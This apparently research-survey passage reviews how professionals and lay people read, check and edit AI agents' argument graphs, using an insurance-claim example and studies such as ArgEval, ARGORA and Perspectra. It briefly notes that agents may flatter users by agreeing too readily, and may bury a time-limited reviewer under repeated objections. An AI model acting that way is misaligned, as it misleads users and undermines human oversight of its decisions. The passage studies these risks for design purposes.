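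The case for graphs is weakest for mistakes of fact. A patient reader could check every step of the verbal puzzles from the puzzle itself, but would have to open the March report to check which flat it describes. Over-trust has no meaning for the choice between prompt help and low premiums, because that choice has no right answer to measure it against.

None of these participants saw a solver's verdict or a computed strength, and none could change a link in the graph. Showing a strength such as 0.68 beside the claim might make people more likely to follow the system, or it might help them see how close the case is.

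The share of wrong answers was also far higher than most reviewers will see: a third in Wang and colleagues' experiment and nine-tenths in Zhou and colleagues'. Suppose an insurer's system is wrong about one claim in 20, and a graph has the same effects as on the hard verbal puzzles, reducing over-trust by 20 percentage points and increasing rejection of correct reasoning by around 4. In every 100 claims, reviewers would then catch one more mistake and wrongly reject about four more correct results. That would be worthwhile if a colleague simply takes a second look at each rejected result, but not if the rejections delay payments to four families.

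## How professionals read and use argument graphs

Professional reviewers might reject fewer sound results than lay reviewers, because a doctor or claims handler already knows much of what a lay person would have to look up. Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled experiment where professionals look for known errors in an argument graph. The research consists mostly of interviews, ratings and reports on single projects, so it shows more about what experts want from an argument than about which mistakes they catch.

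### Arguments for a diagnosis

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues asked eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments to rate computer-generated arguments. The physicians read ten real cases in which a patient had briefly lost consciousness. The cause was an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has psychological causes. On average, the physicians rated their experience with this kind of diagnosis at 4 out of 5 and their experience with AI at 1.7.

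A statistical model picked out relevant findings, and a program inserted them into fixed sentences. The physicians saw only these sentences, not a drawn graph. For one patient who had fainted, the arguments ran roughly like this:

| Type | Generated argument |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The episodes happen only when the patient is standing or walking, and lying down helps, so this is very likely a faint. |
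| Counterfactual | With clear triggers and a fluctuating course, a psychogenic seizure would be most likely. With signs of epilepsy in the brain recording and some episodes that began in other positions, an epileptic seizure would be. |
| Exclusion | There are no clear triggers and no signs of epilepsy in the recording, which makes an epileptic seizure unlikely. There is no psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement, which makes a psychogenic seizure unlikely. |

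In a graph, the attribution argument would become two supports for the diagnosis, and the exclusion argument would become two attacks on each rival diagnosis. The counterfactual argument describes evidence that would change the result, which a graph doesn't normally show.

The physicians found the attribution arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. The other two types were moderately comprehensible, with median ratings above 3 out of 5. The physicians rated the attribution arguments as moderately complete and gave the others low ratings for completeness, even though the others also dealt with the rival diagnoses. Most physicians said they wouldn't use anything similar to explain the case to a colleague.

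The physicians' low scores for the generated exclusion arguments are puzzling because the physicians often argued by exclusion themselves. In the explanations they wrote before seeing the generated ones, they most often called the case typical of its diagnosis. The next most common patterns were ruling out the alternatives and listing symptoms, and many explanations combined two patterns. One physician wrote, in effect, that the history and the seizure were typical and nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

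In interviews afterwards, participants said that nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every patient, because a difficult case needs a different explanation from an obvious one. Some wanted more graphics or statistics, while others worried about having too much to take in.

The physicians' favourite pattern, calling a case typical, would be awkward to put in a graph. The physician compares the whole case with cases seen before, and no single symptom reliably settles this kind of diagnosis. A graph could hold "this is a typical faint" as one node, but a lay reviewer couldn't check it. Splitting the node into symptoms makes it checkable but may lose the judgement the physician was making.

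Subject knowledge can also help a reader spot a false premise in a well-structured argument. The generated arguments about the patient who fainted rest on the premise that the episodes had no clear triggers, but one physician cited triggers as evidence when explaining the same case. The word "triggers" may have had a different meaning in each. A lay reviewer would see nothing wrong with the premise, but a doctor could at least notice the conflict and ask about it.

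None of the ratings measure whether the arguments would improve a diagnosis. The physicians had already made their diagnoses. All eight were right in eight of the ten cases, and their average certainty was 4.1 out of 5, so there was little for an explanation to improve. Liedeker and colleagues also mention an earlier system by Grando and colleagues that used Dung's rules to explain unusual responses to treatment. In some situations, clinicians preferred fewer explanations, and text over graphics.

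### What evidence does and how far to trust it

Professionals in other fields also wanted to know how far they could trust the evidence. *GroundWork*, the system described earlier that builds graphs from collections of documents, gives each node one of Toulmin's roles. The insurance claim would look like this:

- *Claim:* the insurer should pay.
- *Grounds:* photos show a burst pipe.
- *Warrant:* the policy covers burst pipes.
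- *Backing:* a clause in the policy lists them.
- *Qualifier:* up to the policy's limit.
- *Rebuttal:* the damage may be older than the policy.

In *GroundWork*, a rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant. The claims handler could therefore cite the shared wall to challenge a warrant without disputing which flat the March report concerns. Dung's framework doesn't allow this. But *GroundWork* has no semantics for computing which claims to accept. It counts supporting and opposing items, and a language model writes a new judgement when the graph changes, so the conclusion has no formal guarantee.

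The researchers interviewed a data analyst in consulting, a business executive who works on products, a practising lawyer and an immunologist. Each one-hour video call began with questions about how the participant worked with documents. The researchers then demonstrated the system and asked what he or she would inspect next. All four recognised the claims, evidence and objections as part of their own work and liked being able to trace them to a source.

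The links showed what role a document played, such as supporting a claim, but the experts also considered how much it should count. The lawyer first looks at which court made a ruling and how recently. The immunologist gives less weight to papers that haven't passed peer review. The analyst described having to combine a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. The researchers conclude that a system should keep the evidence's role, source, and weight separate.

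A base score combines the last two in one number, which can give the wrong result in the lawyer's example. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, a supreme court ruling with a score of 0.9 attacks it, and several lower-court rulings with scores of 0.3 support it. It takes four lower-court rulings to lift the claim above 0.5 under quadratic energy, and seven under DF-QuAD. But according to the lawyer, the higher court takes precedence however many lower courts disagree. Ranking courts the way value-based frameworks rank values would come closer to legal practice than any choice of scores.

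Counting supports can mislead in medicine too. In a scenario the researchers wrote themselves, someone asks whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing therapy helps patients. The graph contains 16 items in favour and four against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, tumours shrank in 27.7% of patients with the drug and 36.0% without it. The claim depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers states. *GroundWork* marks this warrant as inferred, so the reader can see that it has no source. The scenario is a good argument for showing unstated assumptions, but it isn't evidence that a real immunologist would have spotted this one.

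The four participants understood the labels differently despite their expertise. The immunologist said that every paper in the field follows Toulmin's scheme. The executive described backing as personal background knowledge, warrants as inferences from it, and grounds as a stimulus such as a new conversation, which is quite far from what Toulmin meant. The researchers treat this as a difference in how people reason, but it could also cause misunderstandings if two reviewers worked on the same graph. Each label therefore needs a definition and an example from the reviewer's own field.

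The lawyer usually starts with a claim and looks for material, while the analyst gathers fragments until they form an overall picture. Arranging the fragments also helps the analyst learn what the documents contain, and a finished graph would remove that opportunity. The lawyer warned that attorneys work in different ways and wouldn't want a rigid model. A reviewer who receives a complete graph saves time but may understand the file less well than one who built part of it. This would fit the earlier finding that drawing graphs helped people follow the formal principles.

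### Safety arguments drawn as graphs

Safety engineers have the longest experience reviewing argument graphs. In several industries, a manufacturer has to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that its product is safe enough to use. Many engineers draw it in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). A rectangle contains a goal, such as "the service is available to students". A parallelogram contains the strategy for dividing that goal into smaller ones, an oval contains evidence, and a rounded rectangle contains the context, including any assumptions.

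Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with six to 25 years of experience, including two assessors from a US certifying agency. Seven said the structure of assurance cases helped developers and assessors communicate, and four called the graphs easy to understand. One assessor said they were easy "from a high level". The participants thought the most serious difficulty was finding their way around a large graph, and five recommended adding text and tables. Some worried that a manufacturer might leave out an inconvenient hazard.

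Reviewers may struggle to notice such an omission. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that they usually know less about the system than its developers do. A safety case can also run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer who has to find the argument in it may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, has the clearest counts of the fallacies reviewers find. Two of the researchers independently checked nine pages of GSN from a proposal to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. One marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same, so together they found 29 different ones.

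Some of that gap is trivial, because one flawed inference recurred and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few times. But each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages. Many of the flaws were the kind a lay reviewer could look for. For example, one claim was that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one of its four premises concerned validity. The other three were just statements that someone had specified parts of the training.

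The two reviewers weren't experts in air traffic, yet they also noticed a missing argument in another safety case. It included arguments that each region's airspace was safe, but none about what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. So a reviewer who knows how arguments go wrong can find some omissions without knowing the subject. Without a list of known errors to compare with, though, we can't tell from the counts what share of the fallacies either reviewer found. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with engineers and students to test whether their list of fallacies helps.

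In *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders' cross-validation*, Kuramitsu (2016) followed a graph about Aspen, a website for programming exercises, through two years of real use. A developer and an operator from different firms argued in GSN that their parts of the service were dependable. Kuramitsu, who owned the site, and a teacher who used it could object. Everyone but Kuramitsu was new to such arguments and began with a one-hour lecture on the notation. The graph grew from four elements to 134 across 40 revisions.

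The operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, made nine objections to the developer's claims. One was that a disk might fail, which the developer's argument about data storage hadn't dealt with. The teacher and the owner made almost no objections to the operator's claims, because they didn't know enough about running servers. Nobody objected to the operator's claim that the servers could scale out to handle more traffic when necessary, although the operator had never tested this.

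The site then crashed when 40 students used it at once during a lesson. Part of the cause was an assumption at the top of the graph that 100 students would be working from home, from which the team had estimated at most five simultaneous connections. The operator first suspected software bugs, and the developer found some that looked relevant. They found the untested assumption when they went back over the graph. The graph helped them find the cause of the failure but hadn't helped them prevent it.

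This evidence comes from one project, whose coordinator wrote the report. The reviewers also had an unusual incentive to object, because anyone who didn't object to a claim shared responsibility if it proved false. The same people who could read the graph missed a weak claim when it lay outside their field, and that pattern is believable despite these limitations.

Experts in the right field may still disagree about an objection. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed little about the quality of objections written by a language model, and proposes an automatic classifier to make such ratings more consistent. The classifier would help with careless ratings, but if the experts disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, a single score would hide the disagreement.

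### Diagrams for legal cases

The best controlled experiment on legal diagrams deliberately left out people with legal training. Colen, Cnossen and Verheij, in *How much logical structure is helpful in content-based argumentation software*, gave 43 people, mostly students of AI or psychology, nine cases in Dutch civil law. Everyone received a written summary of the law and one of three diagrams. The first just listed the relevant factors. The second arranged them in a hierarchy and shaded the exceptions. The third also showed whether a conclusion needed all of its factors or only one. The participants marked which factors held and then answered the legal question. The table gives the average number of errors per person:

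| Type of error | Flat list | Hierarchy | Hierarchy with added logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factor or conclusion | 5.47 | 3.29 | 3.07 |
| Invalid inference | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Necessary factor not checked | 4.87 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

People with the hierarchy got 40% fewer factors and conclusions wrong than people with the list. The added logic made no significant difference, perhaps because readers could work it out from the written summary. The advantage of the hierarchy is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the statistical test assumed that the variance of the error counts would be about equal to their mean. For wrong factors and conclusions in the list group, the variance was almost three times the mean.

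AI students, who had studied formal logic, made 0.9 invalid inferences on average, compared with 2.4 for psychology students and 3.6 for everyone else, but they weren't significantly better at getting the factors and conclusions right. Training in logic and knowledge of the law seem to help people avoid different mistakes.

The participants in this experiment solved cases using diagrams that correctly described the law, whereas a reviewer of AI agents has to judge whether the diagram itself is right. Lawyers might also gain less from the hierarchy, since they already know how the factors fit together. Before the experiment, Verheij had suggested that lawyers would benefit more from checklists of legal content than from pictures of an argument's logic.

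Evidence from legal education is no more decisive. *Argument diagramming as focusing device* describes earlier results on graphical arguments as inconclusive. Its own experiment compared law students who used a program called LARGO to diagram arguments made before the US Supreme Court with a group that highlighted and took notes. LARGO also gave students feedback on their diagrams, and the other group received none, so any difference between the groups could have come from the feedback.

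### Experts outside their own subject

The Aspen teacher had professional knowledge of the classroom but reviewed claims about servers as a layperson. Expertise can be split in the same way among people reviewing an insurance file. The claims handler knows about damp, a lawyer knows what the policy covers, and neither may be able to tell whether a photo shows a burst pipe or a loose joint. A system could therefore send each argument to someone who knows its subject. It could start with the unattacked arguments that decide the verdict, because a lack of objections means little if nobody who saw the claim knew enough to object.

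Experience with safety cases also doesn't show that professionals could follow a dispute between agents. Standard GSN presents one side's case, and a reader checks it by working down from each goal to the evidence. It has no symbol for an objection, so the Aspen team had to adapt the context symbol. Readers therefore get no practice with reinstatement, which lay people find hardest, and knowing about epilepsy or contract law wouldn't obviously make it easier. Professionals probably need the same short tutorial and written explanation of each defeated objection as lay people do.

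Samples this small can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. One lawyer can show that a count of supporting documents may misrepresent legal authority. But if a difficulty affects one professional in five, a random sample of four people would include nobody affected 41% of the time, and a sample of eight 17% of the time. These samples also weren't random. The *GroundWork* researchers recruited people they knew, and only nine of the 45 people Cheng and colleagues invited took part, probably those most interested in safety cases. The physicians' ratings cover ten patients but come from only eight people in one specialty.

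Interviews are also poor evidence that professionals would catch errors. Lay people in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to the format they performed worse with, and nobody has checked whether professionals judge their own performance more accurately.

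## How reviewers can challenge a graph

A claims handler who knows that damp can cross a shared wall needs a way to add that knowledge to the graph. With only "approve" and "reject" buttons, the handler could block a payment but couldn't show anyone which step was wrong. In the system that Vasileiou and colleagues sketch, the solver recomputes the result after every change. This takes little computation because the solver runs separately from the language models. In *ArgRE* (2026), where agents negotiate the requirements for a new system, a person can add an argument and get a new result without the agents repeating their negotiation. Its developers haven't yet tested this with practitioners.

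### Six ways to change a graph

In the insurance QBAF, the reply about the other flat (C) attacks the March report (B), and the claim (A) stands at 0.68 under DF-QuAD, above the 0.5 needed for payment. A reviewer could make any of these changes:

| Move | Example | Recomputed | Claim's new strength | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an argument | Remove C. | B, A | 0.40 | Whether C is false |
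| Change a base score | Lower C from 0.7 to 0.2. | C, B, A | 0.48 | How reliable the evidence for C is |
| Delete a link | Keep C but remove its attack on B. | B, A | 0.40 | Whether damp can spread between the flats |
| Relabel a link | Change C's link from a support, recorded by mistake, to an attack. | B, A | 0.68, up from 0.33 | What the two sentences mean |
| Add an argument | Add "the report has the claimant's address on it" as an attack on C, with a base score of 0.85. | C, B, A | 0.44 | What the report says |
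| Attach a source | Link C to the page it cites. | nothing | 0.68 | Where the evidence is |

A lay reviewer can relabel a link just by reading the two arguments it connects. Most other moves require knowledge of the case or of how damp behaves.

A reviewer who finds the claimant's address on the report could reject C or add the address as an attack on it. The insurer refuses either way, but adding the address keeps the reason in the graph, where the next person can check it. Changing a base score leaves the least to check, because a new number doesn't come with a reason. Attaching a source doesn't change any strengths, but it may show someone else that a score is wrong.

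The effect of a reviewer's move also depends on the formula that calculates an argument's strength. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a review system for data about heating and cooling equipment. Agents argue about questions such as what a temperature sensor measures, and an employee called a steward can accept, reject, modify or add arguments. Rejecting an argument removes it completely, but under the system's formula, cutting an unlinked argument's base score from 1 to 0 lowers its strength only from 0.73 to 0.50. A steward who set the score to 0 would probably expect the argument to stop counting.

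### Editing a single case

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns Freedman and colleagues' method into a public website. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and gets a graph with a slider for each argument's base score and buttons for adding attacking and supporting arguments. After each change, the app recomputes the claim's strength. Users can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on.

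Before starting, the user chooses DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or the Euler-based semantics. These are the three formulas that gave the insurance claim scores of 0.68, 0.50 and 0.48, so someone could reverse a close verdict from the settings menu without challenging any argument.

A user can also type new information into a chat, and the app turns it into attackers or supporters. This is easier for a lay reviewer, but a model again labels each link as an attack or a support. If the reviewer types "the March report does describe damp, but in another flat", the model could repeat the earlier mistake and record a support for B. A safer design would follow *GroundWork*, where a model's edit takes effect only if a person accepts it.

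Dejl and colleagues do not describe a way to relabel a link. A reviewer who found C wrongly recorded as supporting B would have to set C's score to zero and add it again as an attacker. They limit generated graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users, but at the widest setting each argument has four attackers and four supporters, so two layers hold 72 arguments besides the claim. The app works with one model and one user at a time, and they report no user study.

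### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction in ArgLLM-App affects only the current case, so the same mistake can return in the next one. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, carries corrections over to later cases. A model uses policy documents to build a general graph for each possible decision and gives each argument a condition, such as a low score on a scale of how well a patient manages daily life. For a new case, a model extracts the facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the decision. If someone changes an argument in the general graph, the change applies to every later case that meets the argument's condition.

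The researchers tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They generated 360 patients by combining values for age, tumour location, general fitness, a genetic marker and sex. An algorithm with rules reviewed by an oncologist labelled each of the 3,240 patient-treatment pairs as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 87.8% for the best result from asking a model directly and 86.8% for the best from an adapted ArgLLM. Other versions of ArgEval did much worse, with the lowest matching 44.3%, probably because a flaw in the general graph affects every patient.

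To test corrections, the researchers took a version that matched 80.1% of the labels and examined its advice for one patient. It ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high, and they corrected each in a different way:

- *Surgery.* The graph had the right reasons against operating, but the model that extracted the facts didn't recognise that they apply to tumours in the thalamus. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of those facts.
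- *Radiotherapy.* They raised the base scores of the attackers and lowered those of the supporters until the treatment's strength fell just below 0.5.

Together, the changes raised the match rate across all patients to 87.8%, adding about 250 correct labels from a single case. Shared corrections can therefore have a large effect, but the conditions here were favourable. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could affect 120 of them. The researchers also knew the right labels when they made the changes, and a reviewer who is unsure of the right answer might improve the match rate much less.

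A mistaken correction spreads just as easily. Suppose an insurer has a general graph for water damage, and a handler has just dealt with a claim where damp came through a shared wall. The handler lowers the general score of "the report concerns another flat" from 0.7 to 0.2. Next month, someone makes a claim like the original one, but the other flat is at the far end of the building. The claim now gets 0.48 instead of 0.68, so the insurer wrongly refuses it, and the handler who made the change may never see that file. The handler should have limited the change to flats that share a wall.

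Before accepting a general correction, software could reduce this risk by rerunning settled cases and listing every verdict that would change. Akhtar and Freeman propose a similar check that a decision must pass before agents can use it as a precedent.

### Which arguments the decision depends on

*ARGORA* helps a reviewer choose what to challenge. Several expert agents each propose an answer, and the program builds a tree of supports and attacks under each one. It then deletes one link at a time and recomputes the strength of the answer:

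impact of an argument = strength with its link − strength without it

In the insurance graph, the photos have an impact of 0.30, C has 0.28 and the March report has −0.12. Without the photos the claim would fall to 0.38, and without C to 0.40. The insurer would refuse to pay in either case. Deleting the March report's attack would raise the claim to 0.80 but wouldn't change the decision. A reviewer who agrees with the payment should therefore check the photos and C first.

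A reviewer who deletes one link at a time can miss the importance of arguments that back each other up. Suppose a second reply to the March report is as strong as C. If only one of the two replies fails, the claim is still at 0.68 and the insurer pays, so the reviewer could easily conclude that neither reply matters. But if both fail, the claim drops to 0.40 and the insurer doesn't pay.

The researchers tested *ARGORA* on seven sets of questions, with three agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, now an old model. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with the best result from four simpler methods, which asked the same model once or took a majority of three answers:

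| Questions | Best simpler method | *ARGORA* | *ARGORA* with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Murder mysteries | 63.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Object placement | 52.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Team allocation | 54.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

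On six of the seven sets, the graph changed a wrong leading answer to a right one more often than it changed a right one to a wrong one. But these results provide little evidence about whether the program identifies the arguments a person should check. The researchers leave that question to future studies with people.

The override in the last column is an automated challenge. A judge model reads the agents' answers and a shortened transcript without seeing the graph. If it is confident enough in a different answer, the program looks for one link whose deletion would make that answer win. Overrides changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. An override could mislead a reviewer, because the program deletes the link to get the judge's answer, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the argument. *ARGORA* records its overrides in a report, and a reviewer's screen should show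 them too.

### Working back from a desired verdict

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin and colleagues also start from the answer someone wants. They give each link a weight from 0 to 1, and the solver multiplies an argument's strength by that weight before passing it along the link. The base score represents how far someone believes an argument, and the weight represents how relevant that argument is to the one it links to. This suits the claims handler who accepts that the March report concerns another flat but doubts that this makes the report irrelevant. The handler can leave C's score alone and lower the weight of its attack on B. If all the weights start at 1, the insurer refuses once the weight of that attack falls below about 0.36.

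The *contestability problem* is to find a new set of weights, w′, that gives the claim a desired strength s:

σ(A) = s, using the weights w′

Their method works in small steps:

1. Change one link's weight very slightly and measure how much the claim's strength changes. Do this for every link.
2. Adjust all the weights in proportion to these effects, keeping each between 0 and 1.
3. Recompute the claim's strength.
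4. Repeat until it is within 0.01 of s, or stop after 1,000 rounds and try again from different weights.

Only strengths within a certain range are possible. For graphs without cycles, Yin and colleagues prove that strength is highest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0, and that a similar setting gives the lowest strength. Every strength in between is also possible. For the insurance claim, the range is 0.10 to 0.80.

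The method was tested on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with the middle of the possible range as the target. It succeeded every time, and the median run took less than 0.12 seconds. It wasn't tested with users.

In one of their examples, a film has a score of 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. Changing the weights is sensible here, because people can care more or less about acting than about writing. It's harder to justify for a question of fact. If a reviewer asked for a strength of 0.48 for the insurance claim, the method would cut the weight of the photos' support to about 0.64 and the weight of C's attack to about 0.67. The insurer would then refuse the claim, although nobody has found a reason to doubt the photos. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) develops a related kind of explanation that lists changes that would lead to a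 more desirable outcome. Reviewers can use such a list to see what would have to be true for the verdict to change, but they should check whether any of it is true before editing the graph.

### Joining the agents' discussion

Two user studies let people challenge agents in conversation and see the discussion mapped. In the first, *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), 12 people recruited online discussed topics such as whether students should use AI for schoolwork. Each person talked with two agents while a third moderated. The program stopped any agent from speaking twice in a row and gave the person at least one of every three turns. A side panel showed points of agreement, open questions and an "argument map". The map was a list of claims with their premises, and participants couldn't edit it directly.

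All 12 participants found the system easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 wanted to use something like it again. Some asked for a more intuitive map. One noticed that the agents sometimes seemed to agree with the user too readily. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may give answers that please people, or disagree only superficially. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants reached better decisions.

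*Perspectra* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative study with 18 students and researchers. Each participant spent 30 minutes developing one research proposal with the Perspectra system and 30 minutes developing another in an ordinary group chat with several agents. In Perspectra, the agents discuss the proposal in a forum, and a map shows which posts support, question or rebut others. Participants could reply to any post, call in a particular agent, or ask one to disagree.

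Participants revised their proposals more often with Perspectra than with the chat, 5.35 times on average compared with 2.19. GPT-5 rated the proposals before and after revision on a seven-point scale. Clarity improved by 0.87 points with Perspectra and 0.39 with the chat, while the difference in overall quality wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the two systems about equally demanding.

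The researchers also sorted participants' messages by purpose. Messages exploring an alternative made up 12.5% of the total with Perspectra and 1.6% with the chat. Critique, the category closest to a challenge, hardly differed (10.9% and 9.5%). A broader category called evaluation was 14.7 percentage points higher with Perspectra. These figures come from few messages, since participants wrote only 51 forum replies in total. In one reply, a participant objected that an agent's proposed imaging method lacked validation. Liu and colleagues counted this as critical thinking, but they didn't measure how often such objections were correct.

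The map may have had little to do with the gains. The chat had no separate threads, its users couldn't pick out one agent, and its agents weren't set up to support or rebut one another, so any of these differences could explain the results.

### Whether challenges make decisions more accurate

None of these studies measures how often people's challenges make a decision more accurate. *ARGSBASE* measured ease of use and people's impressions, and *Perspectra* measured critical thinking and the quality of proposals. The ArgEval researchers measured accuracy before and after a correction, but they made the correction themselves, on one case. In the puzzle experiment, Wang and colleagues counted how often people corrected a wrong answer, but those people couldn't change the graph.

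A proper test would have to count the right verdicts that reviewers spoil as well as the wrong ones they repair. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and h the share of right verdicts that they overturn, accuracy changes by

e × c − (1 − e) × h

Suppose five verdicts in 100 are wrong and reviewers correct three of them. If they also overturn three of the 95 right ones, only about 3%, accuracy stays the same. As the agents become more accurate, reviewers have to be more careful for their challenges to help.

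### Reviewers who edit until they get their answer

A reviewer who wants to refuse the insurance claim can keep adjusting scores until the claim's score falls below 0.5. Showing the new verdict after every edit makes this easier, but hiding it would be a poor solution because people often don't work out for themselves how a changed link affects the conclusion.

A better safeguard is a log that nobody can erase. Akhtar and Freeman's design keeps rejected arguments in the record without counting them, preserves the original wording of modified arguments, and records who made each decision. If the log also kept abandoned edits, a colleague could tell someone who made one well-founded correction from someone who tried nine scores before finding one that gave the result they wanted. Logging helps other people notice bias, though it doesn't prevent it.

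The system could also require a source for every edit. This works well for the March report, which anyone can open, but less well for a handler's experience of damp, which may not be written down anywhere. In such cases, the handler's name and reason should count as a source, marked as professional judgement so that a surveyor can check it. Otherwise the rule would exclude the knowledge that makes professional reviewers useful.

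Some edits should be restricted to certain people. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should be able to question the evidence, its initial weights and the final ranking of the options. A company can allow all of these challenges and still limit who may change the graph. At the insurer, a handler might correct facts in a single file, while a lawyer decides what the policy covers and managers decide how to rank prompt help against low premiums. A change to the general graph should probably need two people, because it affects claims that neither of them will see.

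These limits also have a drawback, because the claimant is most likely to know whether the March report describes their flat. But the claimant also has the most to gain from saying that it doesn't, so the system should let them add arguments and documents but not change scores or delete links.

### When reviewers run out of time

Challenging a graph properly takes time, and a reviewer with a long queue may simply approve everything. Akhtar and Freeman point out that a one-click approval shows that a person agreed but not what they checked. They suggest having a quick model classify each item first and sending only the uncertain ones through a full argument between agents. The steward still reviews every item and can ask for a full argument about any of them. This saves effort, but if the quick model is confident and wrong about an item, the steward would see that item without any objections.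 Sending a random sample of the items it was confident about through a full argument would show how often that happens.

Agents can also outargue a reviewer because they don't run out of time. Suppose the handler adds the claimant's address as an attack on C, which lowers the claim's strength to 0.44. The agents respond with three objections to the address, each with a final strength of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, these objections cut the strength of the handler's argument from 0.85 to 0.11. The claim's strength rises back to 0.65, so the insurer pays, and the handler has three new arguments to answer.

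The system could accept a reply to a person's challenge only if the reply cites evidence that isn't already in the graph, and it could merge replies that repeat one another. It shouldn't ban replies altogether, because C itself began as a reply to an objection and may well have been right. It could also borrow the turn-taking rule from *ARGSBASE*, so that agents can't add more objections while the reviewer is still reading the first. If the handler and the agents still disagree about the address then, the insurer should hold the automatic verdict until a second person has read the report.
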